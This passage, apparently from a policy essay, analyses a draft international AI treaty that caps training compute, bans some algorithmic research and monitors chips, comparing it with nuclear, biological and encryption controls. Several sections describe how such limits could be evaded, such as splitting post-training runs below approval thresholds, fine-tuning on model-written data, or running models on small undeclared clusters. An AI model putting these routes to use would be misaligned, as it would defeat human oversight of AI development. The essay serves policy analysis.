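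Epoch AI doubts even this slower figure, because it extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude from experiments that used less than 10¹⁸ FLOP. The experiments also did not cover improvements in data or anything invented after 2023. Epoch AI notes that models have recently improved without much growth in training computing, which better data would explain more easily than greater scale would.

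If Gundlach and colleagues are right, though, a cap on computing would also slow progress in algorithms somewhat. An idea that helps only at large scale shows little benefit in a small test, so researchers without large clusters might never notice it.

### Fixed quantities in the older treaties

The drafters of the Montreal Protocol never faced anything like this, because a tonne of CFC-11 doesn't become more destructive when chemists become cleverer.

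Plutonium comes closer, because a skilled bomb designer needs less of it than an unskilled one. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kg. In the 1990s Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, calculated that a skilled designer could get an explosion equal to a thousand tonnes of TNT from about 1 kg. They argued that the IAEA's 8 kg figure was far too high, but the agency kept it.

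If Cochran and Paine were right, the uncertainty at the large reprocessing plant described earlier would amount to enough plutonium for 80 bombs a year instead of 10. That is a serious objection to how the agency measures its own success, but it is a single eightfold correction after half a century of weapons design by several governments. If better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model threefold each year, AI developers would achieve an eightfold reduction in under two years. Plutonium also has a minimum, because a designer can compress the metal only so far and below some mass no chain reaction will take hold. Nobody knows of a comparable minimum for training a model. Scher and colleagues suspect that large reductions are still possible, since people learn from far less data than current models do.

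Enrichment technology is probably the fairer comparison. The gaseous diffusion plants of the early Cold War used around 50 times as much electricity as modern centrifuges for the same work, so centrifuges made enrichment plants much easier to hide. But the switch took decades, and inspectors could still compare the enriched uranium with the same 25 kg threshold. An AI treaty would have to manage a similar change every few years, with no fixed quantity to compare against.

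### Lowering the limit

The obvious remedy is to keep lowering the limit. Under Article III of the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body can immediately lower the FLOP limits and the size at which a cluster is covered if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, and the United States or China can veto it.

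The Montreal Protocol shows that governments will accept limits that can be tightened by vote. Its parties can vote to speed up the phase-out of a listed gas, and the new timetable binds everyone without another round of ratification. The 1987 text called only for halving CFC production by the end of the century. Votes in 1990 and 1992 moved industrialised countries to a complete phase-out by 1996.

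Deciding how far to cut would be harder for AI. Article XIII has the technical body test models from declared training runs to see what a given amount of computing can now produce. But any run above 10²² FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list. The tests would therefore show how good the approved methods have become, and reveal little about any better method kept secret.

Each cut to the limit also brings more people under the treaty. A limit of two H100s would cover small laboratories and start-ups, and one below a single H100 would cover some gamers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers, and say that doing so would be morally undesirable anyway. Lowering the limit might keep the treaty useful for a few years, perhaps fewer if the faster estimates are right.

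### Banning the research

The drafters therefore also want to slow the algorithms themselves. They call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" and include them because, in their view, a treaty that limits only computing lets ability grow through better methods. Article VIII restricts four kinds of work:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI, where they would bring it much closer to superintelligence or greatly reduce the computing it needs
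- ways to train a model across scattered sites, or to evade the FLOP limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A division of the technical body would sort this work into controlled research, which governments must monitor, and banned research, which they must prevent. Parties could not fund, host, teach or publish banned research. Work on a specific application, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would stay legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

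Article IX of the draft sets out how governments would check for banned research. Each country would name an agency to stay in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punish violations and give people a secure way to report a forbidden discovery they made by accident. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics, track where they work now, and place auditors inside selected organisations. The draft also relies on whistleblowers to report banned research and hidden chips.

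This is feasible only if there are few enough people to check. Scher and colleagues added up the contributors named in six major model reports to get 2,708, and estimated that the leading AI companies together employ about 5,000 technical staff. They think a few hundred of these staff matter most. The head of one Amazon laboratory said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a leading model.

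| Group | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| People critical to the leading models | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at the leading AI companies | 5,000 |
| Attendees at the main AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main chip companies | 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions |

Inspectors who interviewed 5,000 people twice a year would hold about 40 interviews each working day, which a modest agency could manage. Interviewing all the conference attendees that often would take 560 a day. The count of 5,000 probably leaves out people who matter. If better data drives much of the progress, as Epoch AI suspects, a ban would also have to cover the contractors who write, filter and select training data. The draft lists data curation among the methods used to create leading models, but its headcount doesn't include these contractors.

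The draft weakens its interviews by letting the researcher's home government supervise them, a rule meant to prevent misconduct by the foreign interviewers. A scientist on a secret state project would then be questioned in front of the state that ran it. UN inspectors ran into this problem in Iraq shortly before the 2003 war, when few scientists would talk to them without an official or a tape recorder in the room.

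Scher and colleagues concede that a small effort might escape detection, particularly if its approach needs only a few people and ordinary computers, but they expect intelligence agencies to notice large ones.

### Scientific freedom and secrecy

Critics can fairly object that such a ban would restrict a lot of ordinary science. Gundlach and colleagues tested techniques such as optimisers, the rules that set how much each weight changes during training. Researchers can use these to train any neural network, including one that analyses X-rays. Medical research on a better optimiser for X-ray models would be legal until somebody found that it also halved the cost of training a language model. The division could rule on such cases, but researchers would want a ruling before they published, and many would avoid the subject.

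The drafters reply that the restriction can be "relatively narrow", with negligible harm outside AI, though they accept that it may have to be broad within AI. They also cite precedents. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar agreed to forgo the most dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. Since 1946, American law has treated information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it.

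The secrecy law is a weaker precedent than it seems. In 1979 the US government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from describing how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. Scher and colleagues also cite the rules that treated encryption as a munition until 1996. By then PGP, a free encryption program released in 1991, had spread around the world. Algorithms are as easy to copy as a model's weights, and much smaller.

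Secrecy would also cause trouble inside the treaty. A researcher who happened to find a method that cut training costs tenfold would have to report it to the technical body. The report would then go to the United States and China, the two governments best able to use the method.

Another worry is that a register of scientists, with interviews and penalties, would suit an authoritarian government very well. The drafters accept that governments could abuse it, but argue that the present course is worse because whoever controlled an obedient superintelligence, perhaps fewer than ten people, could hold power nobody could challenge. That reply is persuasive only to people who already expect superintelligence fairly soon, since to others the ban seems to do large and certain harm in order to prevent a speculative one.

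The better argument for the ban is that it could work even if some people broke it. Past rates of algorithmic progress came from thousands of well-funded people who published, changed jobs and tested ideas on large clusters. Under a ban, most researchers would obey the law, and the few who didn't would have to work in secret with little computing. Progress would very likely slow by an unknown amount, perhaps enough for the adjustable limits to keep up.

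### When the researcher is a model

Article IX provides for checks on people, but AI is taking over part of their work. Scher and colleagues noted that some large technology companies were already claiming in 2025 that AI wrote a substantial fraction of their code, and models have improved a good deal since. Inspectors cannot track an AI system's employment, and offers of asylum to researchers and their families do not apply to it. If a model could do a researcher's work, a government could expand its research by running more copies on declared chips, without adding anyone to the list of 5,000 names.

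The drafters' answer is that governments must stop before anyone trains a model that can largely automate AI research, because afterwards a treaty would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. They expect this to require more invasive measures, and their draft concentrates on training.

A shortage of computing might hold automated researchers back, because they would still have to test their ideas. But the draft leaves training runs below 10²² FLOP unsupervised. Sixteen undeclared H100s could repeat the largest experiments of the kind Gundlach and colleagues ran, at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, in roughly a minute each, or 10,000 in a week. If the benefits of the most valuable ideas appear only at large scale, though, few of those runs would reveal one. Epoch AI calls this argument suggestive and the evidence for it shaky, and sees plausible ways for automated researchers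 to get around the shortage.

Estimates of how much progress each extra unit of research effort produces are just as unsettled. Above a certain value, AI systems that improve AI would speed up their own progress even with a fixed supply of chips, and below it the acceleration would fade. Epoch AI reports that published estimates fall on both sides of that value.

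## What chip controls can do before and after a model is trained

Developers cannot produce a model's weights without enough chips to train it. After training, the supply of chips limits how many copies people can run and how much computation each copy can use for an answer. Chip controls have the most effect during training, and researchers disagree about how much they can still do afterwards.

The table uses an imaginary model to show where chip controls lose their effect. The model has a trillion weights, like Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, and its training took about as much computing as DeepSeek-R1's, with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training and 6 × 10²³ FLOP of reinforcement learning. The chip times assume an effective speed of 990 trillion operations a second for each H100, as Scher and colleagues do. The figures for running the model are rough estimates, explained later.

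| Stage | Computing | H100s needed | Who holds them | What a treaty body could still stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,000 for 35 days | The developer or its cloud provider | The run, and with it the weights |
| Reinforcement learning | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | 1,000 for 7 days | The developer, or anyone with enough chips once the model is public | The improvement, but not the model |
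| Light fine-tuning | Under 10²⁰ FLOP | 16 for under 2 hours | Anyone with two servers | Nothing |
| Release | Almost none | None | Nobody | Publication, but only beforehand |
| Private use | Depends on the task | 16 | Anyone with about $500,000 | Nothing under the MIRI draft |
| Use by 100 million people a day | Continuous | About 46,000 | Large companies | Most of it |

### Stopping a model before it exists

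Sixteen H100s would take six years to complete the pre-training run, so the developer needs about a thousand chips, as in the table. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the developer would have to declare those chips, and a run of this size would be illegal even if it did. A smaller run that needs approval could begin only after inspectors from the United States and China had both agreed in writing at the site, and the technical body could ask for copies of the weights during training. Preventing a run also removes the need to search for copies of the model later.

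Catching a run partway through is less satisfactory. A government that discovers an illegal run must report and halt it, and the run may resume only with the technical body's approval, but the clause doesn't mention the weights the developer has already saved. If inspectors stopped the imaginary run on day 28 of 35, the last saved weights would have received 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, more than twice the limit. They would probably be nearly as capable as the finished model, and just as easy to copy. The drafters should at least say what happens to such files.

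Prevention also lasts only as long as governments stay in the agreement. A government that left with 100,000 H100s could pre-train the imaginary model in under nine hours, if the chips worked together perfectly. Scher and colleagues considered getting rid of the world's AI chips and their supply chain, after which a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because they think inspectors can monitor chips well enough, and because keeping the chips lets people continue using today's AI. That choice leaves much less warning time, so the agreement depends on how quickly other governments would react.

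A finished model can be contained only until its developer publishes it, because nobody can recall it afterwards. Chip rules can't prevent publication, which takes almost no computing. The draft's articles on training, chips and research don't expressly forbid a company to publish a model that it trained before the agreement. This gap is surprising, because only a handful of companies hold unpublished models stronger than the best public ones, and publication is about the easiest violation to detect.

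### Further training of existing models

Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would come too late for the 50 to 100 models that had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of which anyone could download. They write that stopping people from using these models isn't feasible, but stopping large modifications is. They therefore limit further training of any model that existed before the agreement to 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of what a new model may use. The lower limit makes sense because an old model may already have been trained with more computing than the draft allows for any new one.

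Whether 10²³ is the right number depends on how much computing post-training uses and how much it improves a model. Reasoning training now uses the most computing of any kind of post-training. It teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering, largely by reinforcement learning. Most developers publish little about it. The table gives estimates for four models from 2025.

| Model | Computing for reasoning training | Compared with the limit |
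|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning | Under 10²⁰ FLOP | Less than a thousandth |
| Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra | About 10²³ FLOP | About equal |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 6 × 10²³ FLOP | 6 times |
| xAI's Grok 4 | About 10²⁶ FLOP | 1,000 times |

The Microsoft and Nvidia figures come from The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, and the R1 figure comes from Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*. The Grok 4 figure comes from *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Toby Ord of Oxford University.

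Reasoning training can greatly improve a model with little extra computing. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, OpenAI's o1 did far better than GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, on PhD-level science questions and competition mathematics. The gain came from reasoning training and did not require much more computing. DeepSeek spent only about $1 million on reinforcement learning for R1, according to Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models*, when leading companies often spent tens of millions on pre-training a single model.

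The limit would have stopped DeepSeek from training R1 as it did. Nvidia's run would have been borderline, and a run the size of Microsoft's wouldn't need approval, since 16 H100s could finish it in under two hours. Both Nvidia and Microsoft relied heavily on training text written by other AI systems, so much of the compute-heavy work had already happened elsewhere.

The limit looks more effective after a closer look at Nvidia's run. The run took about 140,000 H100-hours, so 16 H100s would have needed a year. The drafters assume that 16 H100s could do 10²³ FLOP in 73 days, but Nvidia's run apparently got only about a fifth of the chips' rated speed. The best open models of 2026 have also already had reasoning training, so another 10²³ FLOP would presumably add less to them than it did to models that had none.

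Returns on reinforcement learning also seem to fall quickly. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord finds from OpenAI's benchmark results that a developer of a reasoning model typically needs 10,000 times more computing for reinforcement learning to match the gain from using 100 times more computing on each answer. Grok 4 may be an example, since its enormous post-training run doesn't seem to have improved it significantly, though Ord calls that evidence inconclusive.

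If gains take that much computing, a cap at 10²³ FLOP keeps old models from improving much through reinforcement learning. It also gives people a reason to use more computing per answer, which the draft doesn't limit. If Ord's ratio held at smaller scales, DeepSeek could have stayed just within the cap by using a sixth as much computing for reinforcement learning, and made up the lost performance with about 2.4 times as much computing per answer (√6 ≈ 2.4).

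The wording of the limit also needs to be more precise. The limit applies to a post-training run, but the draft doesn't specify whether successive runs on the same model are added together. A dozen runs of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP would total more than 10²³ FLOP, yet each would stay below the level that requires approval and take 16 H100s less than a week.

### Using a model to make training data

Developers can move part of the work outside the draft's count by having a model write the training text. R1 wrote about 2 trillion tokens of attempted answers during its reinforcement learning, which gives an idea of the possible scale. A developer could split such a run into two steps. First, it would have the model attempt millions of mathematics and programming problems, as a very heavy user might, and keep the answers that a checking program marked as correct. Then it would fine-tune the model on those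 answers, and only this second step would change the weights.

Suppose the developer kept 1 per cent of the 2 trillion tokens, or 20 billion. A model built like DeepSeek's uses about 37 billion of its weights for each token, so at the usual six operations per weight per token:

6 × 37 billion × 20 billion ≈ 4.4 × 10²¹ FLOP

That is less than half the level at which the draft requires approval. The writing could take place on chips that inspectors had made useless for training. Ten groups of 128 chips with slow outside connections, each writing the 100,000 tokens a second assumed earlier, would produce 2 trillion tokens in about 23 days. Nobody has shown that this would work as well as true reinforcement learning, but it would look like permitted use at every stage unless inspectors read the answers.

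Ord describes a more powerful version and cites DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero as a precedent. In 2017 that program learned the board game Go in a loop. It searched many moves ahead, trained itself to choose similar moves without the search, and then searched again from that better starting point. After 36 hours of training it was stronger than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0.

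Ord says it isn't at all clear that such a loop would work for language models, and as of October 2025 he had seen no laboratory make it work. But Scher and colleagues write that a method that made much better use of fine-tuning or inference would be a major risk to their agreement, partly because it might come with little warning.

### What 16 chips can run

Once the imaginary model is public, running it takes far fewer chips than training it did. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the largest set that the draft lets people keep undeclared can hold the whole model at one byte per weight:

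16 chips × 80 GB = 1,280 GB

1 trillion weights × 1 byte = 1,000 GB

The remaining 280 GB is for the model's working data on each conversation. Anyone can try this with Kimi K2 Thinking. The chips could hold two copies of it at half a byte per weight, which is close to how Moonshot packed its larger K3. The owner would also be within the rules, because the draft bans using undeclared chips for prohibited training but not for running a model.

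How many people the cluster could serve depends on the software and on how many requests it handles together. Models of this size usually send each token through only a small part of their weights, so 4,000 tokens a second for the whole cluster is a reasonable guess. At 20 tokens a second for each user, faster than most people read, it could serve 200 people at once. Over a day it would write:

4,000 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 346 million tokens

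A cluster of 16 H100s could serve about 35,000 people a day at 10,000 tokens each, which is enough for several long conversations. A company with 100 million daily users would need nearly 2,900 of these clusters, or about 46,000 H100s, and more for busy hours. Intelligence agencies can probably find data centres of that size. A treaty body could therefore still restrict a mass service built on a published model, but it couldn't do much about a group of 200 people.

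Some harmful projects would fall between these sizes. If the nearly 700 agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 had used a model like this one and each had needed 20 tokens a second, 56 H100s could have run them all. The draft would require the owner to declare that many chips, but inspectors might not find them.

### Longer thinking and the cost of an answer

These numbers assume fairly short answers, and reasoning models can use far more computing on a hard question. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, March 2025) uses this point to make the best argument that chips still matter after release. Someone who steals or downloads the weights avoids the cost of training but still pays for the computing behind every answer. If training computing leveled off while developers increased the computing used for each answer a hundredfold, running the model at the scale of today's leading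 services would cost much more than training it.

On the figures above, 16 H100s would then serve 2 people at once instead of 200. A service for 100 million people would need 4.6 million H100s, equal to nearly a quarter of the world's roughly 20 million leading AI chips. The same hundredfold increase would also slow the arrival of a new model. Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the chips used to train a leading model can run millions of copies of it. The increase would cut this to tens of thousands.

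By October, Ord had softened the argument. He wrote that long reasoning "somewhat" reduces the importance of open weights, except for people who need only a few very good answers, for instance about chemical or biological weapons. These people don't need to run a model at scale, and longer reasoning helps them because it brings more models up to the level they need.

A rule of thumb in Ord's March paper shows how large this effect could be. It counts in orders of magnitude, or powers of ten:

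effective training = pre-training + 0.7 × extra inference

A model trained at the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, with 10,000 (10⁴) times the usual computing per answer, would perform like one trained with far more:

24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, or about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is around 30 times the estimated training compute of GPT-4. If an ordinary answer takes 1,000 tokens, an answer to one of these hard questions takes 10 million. The 16-chip cluster could produce it in about 42 minutes by making many attempts in parallel, or 34 such answers a day.

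The rule probably overstates what a small cluster can do. Ord notes that many techniques stop improving beyond a certain amount of computing, and that getting past this limit takes substantial research. Developers are making progress, though, and OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much computing as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. Longer reasoning also helps most when somebody can check the answer objectively. A hacker can test an attack right away, whereas testing a recipe for a nerve agent requires a laboratory. Hacking therefore seems a more immediate worry than Ord's own example.

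The draft would do little to slow this research. Its definition of the methods used to create leading models excludes anything that doesn't change the weights, such as prompting, and the only AI methods on its list of restricted research are training methods. Someone who found a better way to combine 10,000 attempts would probably be within the rules, unless the technical body decided the discovery brought superintelligence materially closer.

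In *The Inference Gap*, a 2026 conference presentation, Caparelli Piochi proposes that regulators govern reasoning effort, meaning how much reasoning a model does for a request. Developers would declare the maximum their service allows per request, and testers would look for dangerous abilities at that setting. This would make capability tests more accurate. It works only where the developer runs the model, because anyone who downloads the weights can choose their own setting. For open-weight models, he proposes only a disclosure in the documentation.

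### Who could still control use

Scher and colleagues want governments to act before anyone trains a dangerous model, because policing use is more invasive than policing training. Inspectors policing training have to tell it apart from other computing, but to police use they would need to know what people were asking models for. Many AI companies already watch for users who want help with biological weapons. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how thorough this monitoring is, and that checking use might become impossible as models improve.

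Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors would also need to know about every running copy. They suggest security strong enough to keep the weights inside a data centre that inspectors watch closely. That could work for an unpublished model, but not for Kimi K2 Thinking, whose weights are already public.

Other researchers see more room for control after training. Lennart Heim, who studies AI computing, said in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute* that Chinese developers could probably still get the roughly 20,000 chips then needed to train a leading model. He suggested that the real question might be whether export controls left them enough chips to serve users on a large scale, but he didn't claim to know the answer. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests that heavy reasoning could push users towards cloud companies, which could check who their customers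 are. It also predicts that distillation will move some use back to private machines.

Cloud companies already have some of the necessary records, since their bills show which chips a customer rented and for how long. Ansari rates this information as ready for regulators to use. One proposal he cites would have a provider add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal limit, without looking at the customer's code or data. This method suits a limit on training. On the drafters' assumptions, 10²³ FLOP takes about 28,000 H100-hours, so a provider could start asking questions at 14,000. Chip-hours can't identify harmful use, though, because a hospital's chatbot and a hacker's agents can use the same number. Customers can also divide their work among several providers or buy their own chips.

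*Beyond Training* rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and restricting the use of models. Ansari finds that companies already run the basic technology for 15 of them, but that these are ready only for use against users of low to medium capability, and only if the provider cooperates. None of the 20 is adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Checks that a cloud platform makes from outside the model may still work after someone has fine-tuned away the model's own safeguards. A second rater scored seven of the mechanisms and agreed exactly on five. Ansari also warns that monitoring individual requests intrudes on privacy much more directly than monitoring training runs.

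Controls on use are probably most realistic at the scale Baker and colleagues cover, thousands of chips used for months, which includes mass deployment but not smaller uses. One of their examples is a rule that a company may not widely deploy a powerful new model until the model has passed agreed tests and the company has dealt with any unmanageable risks. Inspectors in large data centres could in principle verify that rule, but they couldn't stop someone from running an older model in an office.

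The disagreement is largely about which harms matter most. Scher and colleagues fear a single superintelligence, and they would not feel safer if it ran on only a few chips. A government worried about mass surveillance or a rival's millions of automated workers has good reason to care about the number of copies, and rules on large data centres remain useful for that purpose. Small groups that want to misuse a published model are a problem for both sides, because they need too few chips for anyone to notice.

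The number of chips needed for any particular ability keeps falling. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites the Qwen3.5 models of February 2026, whose smaller versions came with official instructions and compressed files for running them on personal machines. At half a byte per weight, a model with 32 billion weights takes up 16 GB and fits on one RTX 4090 gaming card. Longer reasoning may mean that the newest abilities need more chips, while distillation and better algorithms reduce the number needed for older ones. Controls on the chips used to run models therefore delay the spread of a new ability, probably by a few years at most.

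Chips could in principle limit their own use, whatever model they run. In one design Ansari describes, each chip has thousands of tiny security blocks and a usage allowance that shrinks with every authorised computation. When the allowance ran out, the owner would need a new licence. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100's area, but no working prototype exists. H100s already in use would stay unmetered until they wore out. On the timetable Ansari cites for such mechanisms, a programme started now would cover enough chips sometime between 2032 and 2034.

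## Treaties and laws that control acts or information instead of materials

Nobody can count the copies of a model's weights, so a critic might say that the drafters were wrong to start from treaties that count things. Governments also forbid setting off nuclear explosions, growing germs for war, exporting certain software and sharing images of child abuse. None of these rules requires matching a stock to a ledger, so they look closer to the problem of AI models than the rules on uranium do. Their record is mixed, and some of what made them work is missing for models.

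### The size of a nuclear test

The 1963 test ban prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, space and the sea, but allowed underground tests as long as no debris crossed a border. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 then limited Soviet and American underground tests to 150 kilotons, more than ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb.

Scher and colleagues cite this limit as a precedent for their caps on training, and it is one of their better precedents. Both rules limit the size of an act, so neither requires an inventory. A bomb test, like a training run, also produces something that nobody can take away afterwards, in this case data about the bomb's design.

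A numerical limit leaves less room to argue over wording, but this one led to a long dispute about measurement. Seismologists estimate the size of an underground explosion from the waves it sends through rock. American analysts had calibrated their method mainly on tests in Nevada, where hot rock absorbs much of the energy. The Soviet site in Kazakhstan sits on cold, solid rock that carries waves well, so the same bomb looked bigger there.

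In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) traced such claims to the difference in geology. A year later the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on science, reported that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests seemed to exceed the limit. About as many American tests did too when analysts used the same method. Random error would produce that result if both sides had complied.

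At the time, estimates of a test's yield could be off by a factor of two, so a 150-kiloton test might be estimated at anywhere from 75 to 300 kilotons. OTA argued that a cheat couldn't exploit the random part of this error. If a government tested at 200 kilotons on a well-calibrated site, about one test in five would be estimated at below 150, but the chance of this happening five times in a row is about 4 in 10,000. This argument relies on weapons designers needing many tests, and a developer who wants a forbidden model may need only one training run.

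Measuring training compute to within a factor of two would still be good enough. At the threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency that Scher and colleagues use, an error of that size amounts to less than eight months of progress. Detecting the training run is harder than measuring its compute.

Some of the treaty's practical arrangements would suit an AI agreement. According to *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a short history from the Federation of American Scientists, the two governments agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would be grounds for consultation and not violations. Article IV of the draft by Scher and colleagues has no such allowance, although an honest developer could misjudge a run's total by a few per cent. Under the 1974 treaty, each side would also tell the other about the geology of its test sites and the size of certain tests, so that both could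 correct their instruments. Neither side ratified it for 16 years. It came into force in December 1990, after a new protocol added on-site inspection for tests planned above 35 kilotons and direct measurement of the shock wave for those planned above 50.

Governments could calibrate in the same way for AI by training models of known size in a data centre fitted with both sides' meters. Baker and colleagues say that predicting a job's power use from its code and hardware still needs research, and these training runs would supply the data.

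The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests seems to have held, but it achieved less than its supporters hoped. The treaty text published by FAS caps the size of each test but requires the parties only to keep the number "to a minimum". They carried out hundreds more tests, and OTA noted that the test treaties had not prevented new types of warhead. A cap on the size of each AI training run would leave a similar gap, because developers could keep improving models while staying under it.

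### Tests too small to identify

How low a limit on nuclear tests can go depends on how well monitors can distinguish tests from other events, such as mining blasts. OTA judged in 1988 that instruments outside the Soviet Union could reliably monitor tests above 10 kilotons. Below that, a country might cheat by muffling the explosion in a large underground cavity and claiming that the remaining signal came from mining. Below 1 or 2 kilotons, OTA found no convincing evidence that anyone could confidently identify a muffled test.

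Ordinary computing can hide a training run much as an industrial explosion can hide a nuclear test, and it is far more common. Industrial explosions of 1 to 10 kilotons happened less than once a year, whereas hundreds of data centres draw enough power to exceed the draft's training limit within days.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans nuclear explosions of every size. Its monitoring network can detect a blast equal to about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb, and it detected all six of North Korea's declared tests (Hansler and Atwood, 2026, *US accuses China of secret nuclear test*). In February 2026, American officials claimed that China had carried out a small test in June 2020 and had muffled others. A single station, in Kazakhstan, had recorded two tiny tremors 12 seconds apart. A Norwegian seismologist quoted in NPR's *U.S. releases new details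 on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) could neither confirm nor deny that they came from a nuclear test.

Inspectors might have settled the matter by visiting the site, but the treaty's inspections can't begin until it enters into force, which still requires ratification by nine states, including the United States and China. Even so, Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) counts 188 signatures and no state that openly violates the treaty. North Korea, which never signed, is the only country to have declared a test since 1998.

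That is a good record for a treaty not yet in force. It depends on seismic waves from a large explosion crossing borders whether or not the host government agrees. The only signs of a training run that can be detected from abroad are heat and power use, which could come from any data centre.

### Organisms that multiply

Germs resemble model weights more closely than uranium does, because they copy themselves. A bacterium that divides every half hour can have a billion descendants in 15 hours. A laboratory can therefore give away a sample without losing anything, and the number of vials it holds is a poor guide to how much it could produce by the next week.

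The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, sets no numerical limits. Parties may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins of types and in amounts "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The chemical treaty has the same kind of purpose test, but it also has inspectors, which the biological treaty lacks. A government that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused or an ally may hold a veto. Negotiators spent six years on an inspection protocol, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats.

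The Soviet Union helped to write the Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, officially a civilian drug organisation, and the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the United States could not prove its suspicions. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989, did the most to expose the programme. Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. Scientists who went to Sverdlovsk that year worked out that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on one day in 1979.

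This case gives reason to doubt that insiders would expose a banned AI project. A very large workforce kept the programme's scale secret for about 15 years, in a state that severely punished anyone who talked. Even after an anthrax leak killed dozens of people, the cause remained in dispute while the government controlled the site. A training run that went wrong might leave less evidence than the anthrax did.

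Germs also show how hard it is to be sure that no copies remain. After smallpox was wiped out, the world's governments agreed to keep the virus in only two laboratories, one American and one Soviet. In 2014, workers clearing a storeroom near Washington found six forgotten vials, two of which held virus that could still grow.

But organisms have some physical properties that make them easier to control than model weights. They need the right conditions to grow, they can lose their potency, and a genetic test can identify a listed strain no matter who holds it. Turning a culture into a weapon is also difficult. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from a roof in Tokyo and harmed nobody, partly because it had used a harmless vaccine strain. A downloaded model, by contrast, already works. So the comparison with organisms holds for copying, but it understates the difficulty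 of controlling AI models at nearly every later step.

Domestic law has done better at controlling transfers of dangerous organisms. In 1995 an American, Larry Wayne Harris, ordered plague bacteria by post from a culture collection, claiming to run a laboratory. Congress responded by requiring laboratories that send or receive the most dangerous organisms to register first. Websites that host AI models could make similar checks, but these would stop controlling access once one approved recipient reposted the file.

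### Encryption exports

American controls on encryption are a long-running attempt to stop software from crossing a border. When American law treated strong encryption as a munition, exporters needed a licence from the State Department. In 1994 officials let people export a book containing encryption source code, but not a floppy disk with the same code on it.

The State Department refused Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, permission to share an encryption program and the paper describing it (Rozenshtein, 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*). Bernstein sued and won, first in a district court and then before a three-judge appeals panel. The full appeals court withdrew the panel's ruling and agreed to rehear the case, but the government settled and let him post his work.

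The rules also set a threshold for key length. From 1992 companies could readily export products with 40-bit keys, meaning an attacker had to try about a trillion possibilities. In 1995 a French researcher broke a message protected by the export version of the Netscape browser in eight days. Officials later allowed 56-bit keys, which have 65,536 times as many possibilities. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in less than three days.

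A FLOP limit permits weak AI models because they are harmless, whereas the encryption rule permitted weak encryption because American spies could read it. Both rules set a numerical threshold that becomes outdated as computing gets cheaper or methods improve.

Breaches of U.S. export controls on encryption were easy to see but hard to punish. Federal investigators pursued Phil Zimmermann, whose encryption program PGP had spread abroad, for about three years and closed the case in 1996 without charges. By then foreign companies were selling strong encryption, and online shops needed it. In January 2000 the Commerce Department let people post encryption source code on the internet as long as they notified the government.

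The controls did limit ordinary use of strong encryption. Anyone determined to get it could find it, but for most of the 1990s American companies exported the standard browsers with weak encryption, and most people use whatever comes with their software. A control on weights might likewise delay mass use more than it delayed skilled groups, which are what Scher and colleagues mainly fear.

### Wassenaar and the rule on closed weights

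The international counterpart is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which 42 countries, not including China, use to coordinate their export controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. Each government applies the shared control lists through its own law. Changes to the lists need every member's consent, so Russia, which is a member, can block them.

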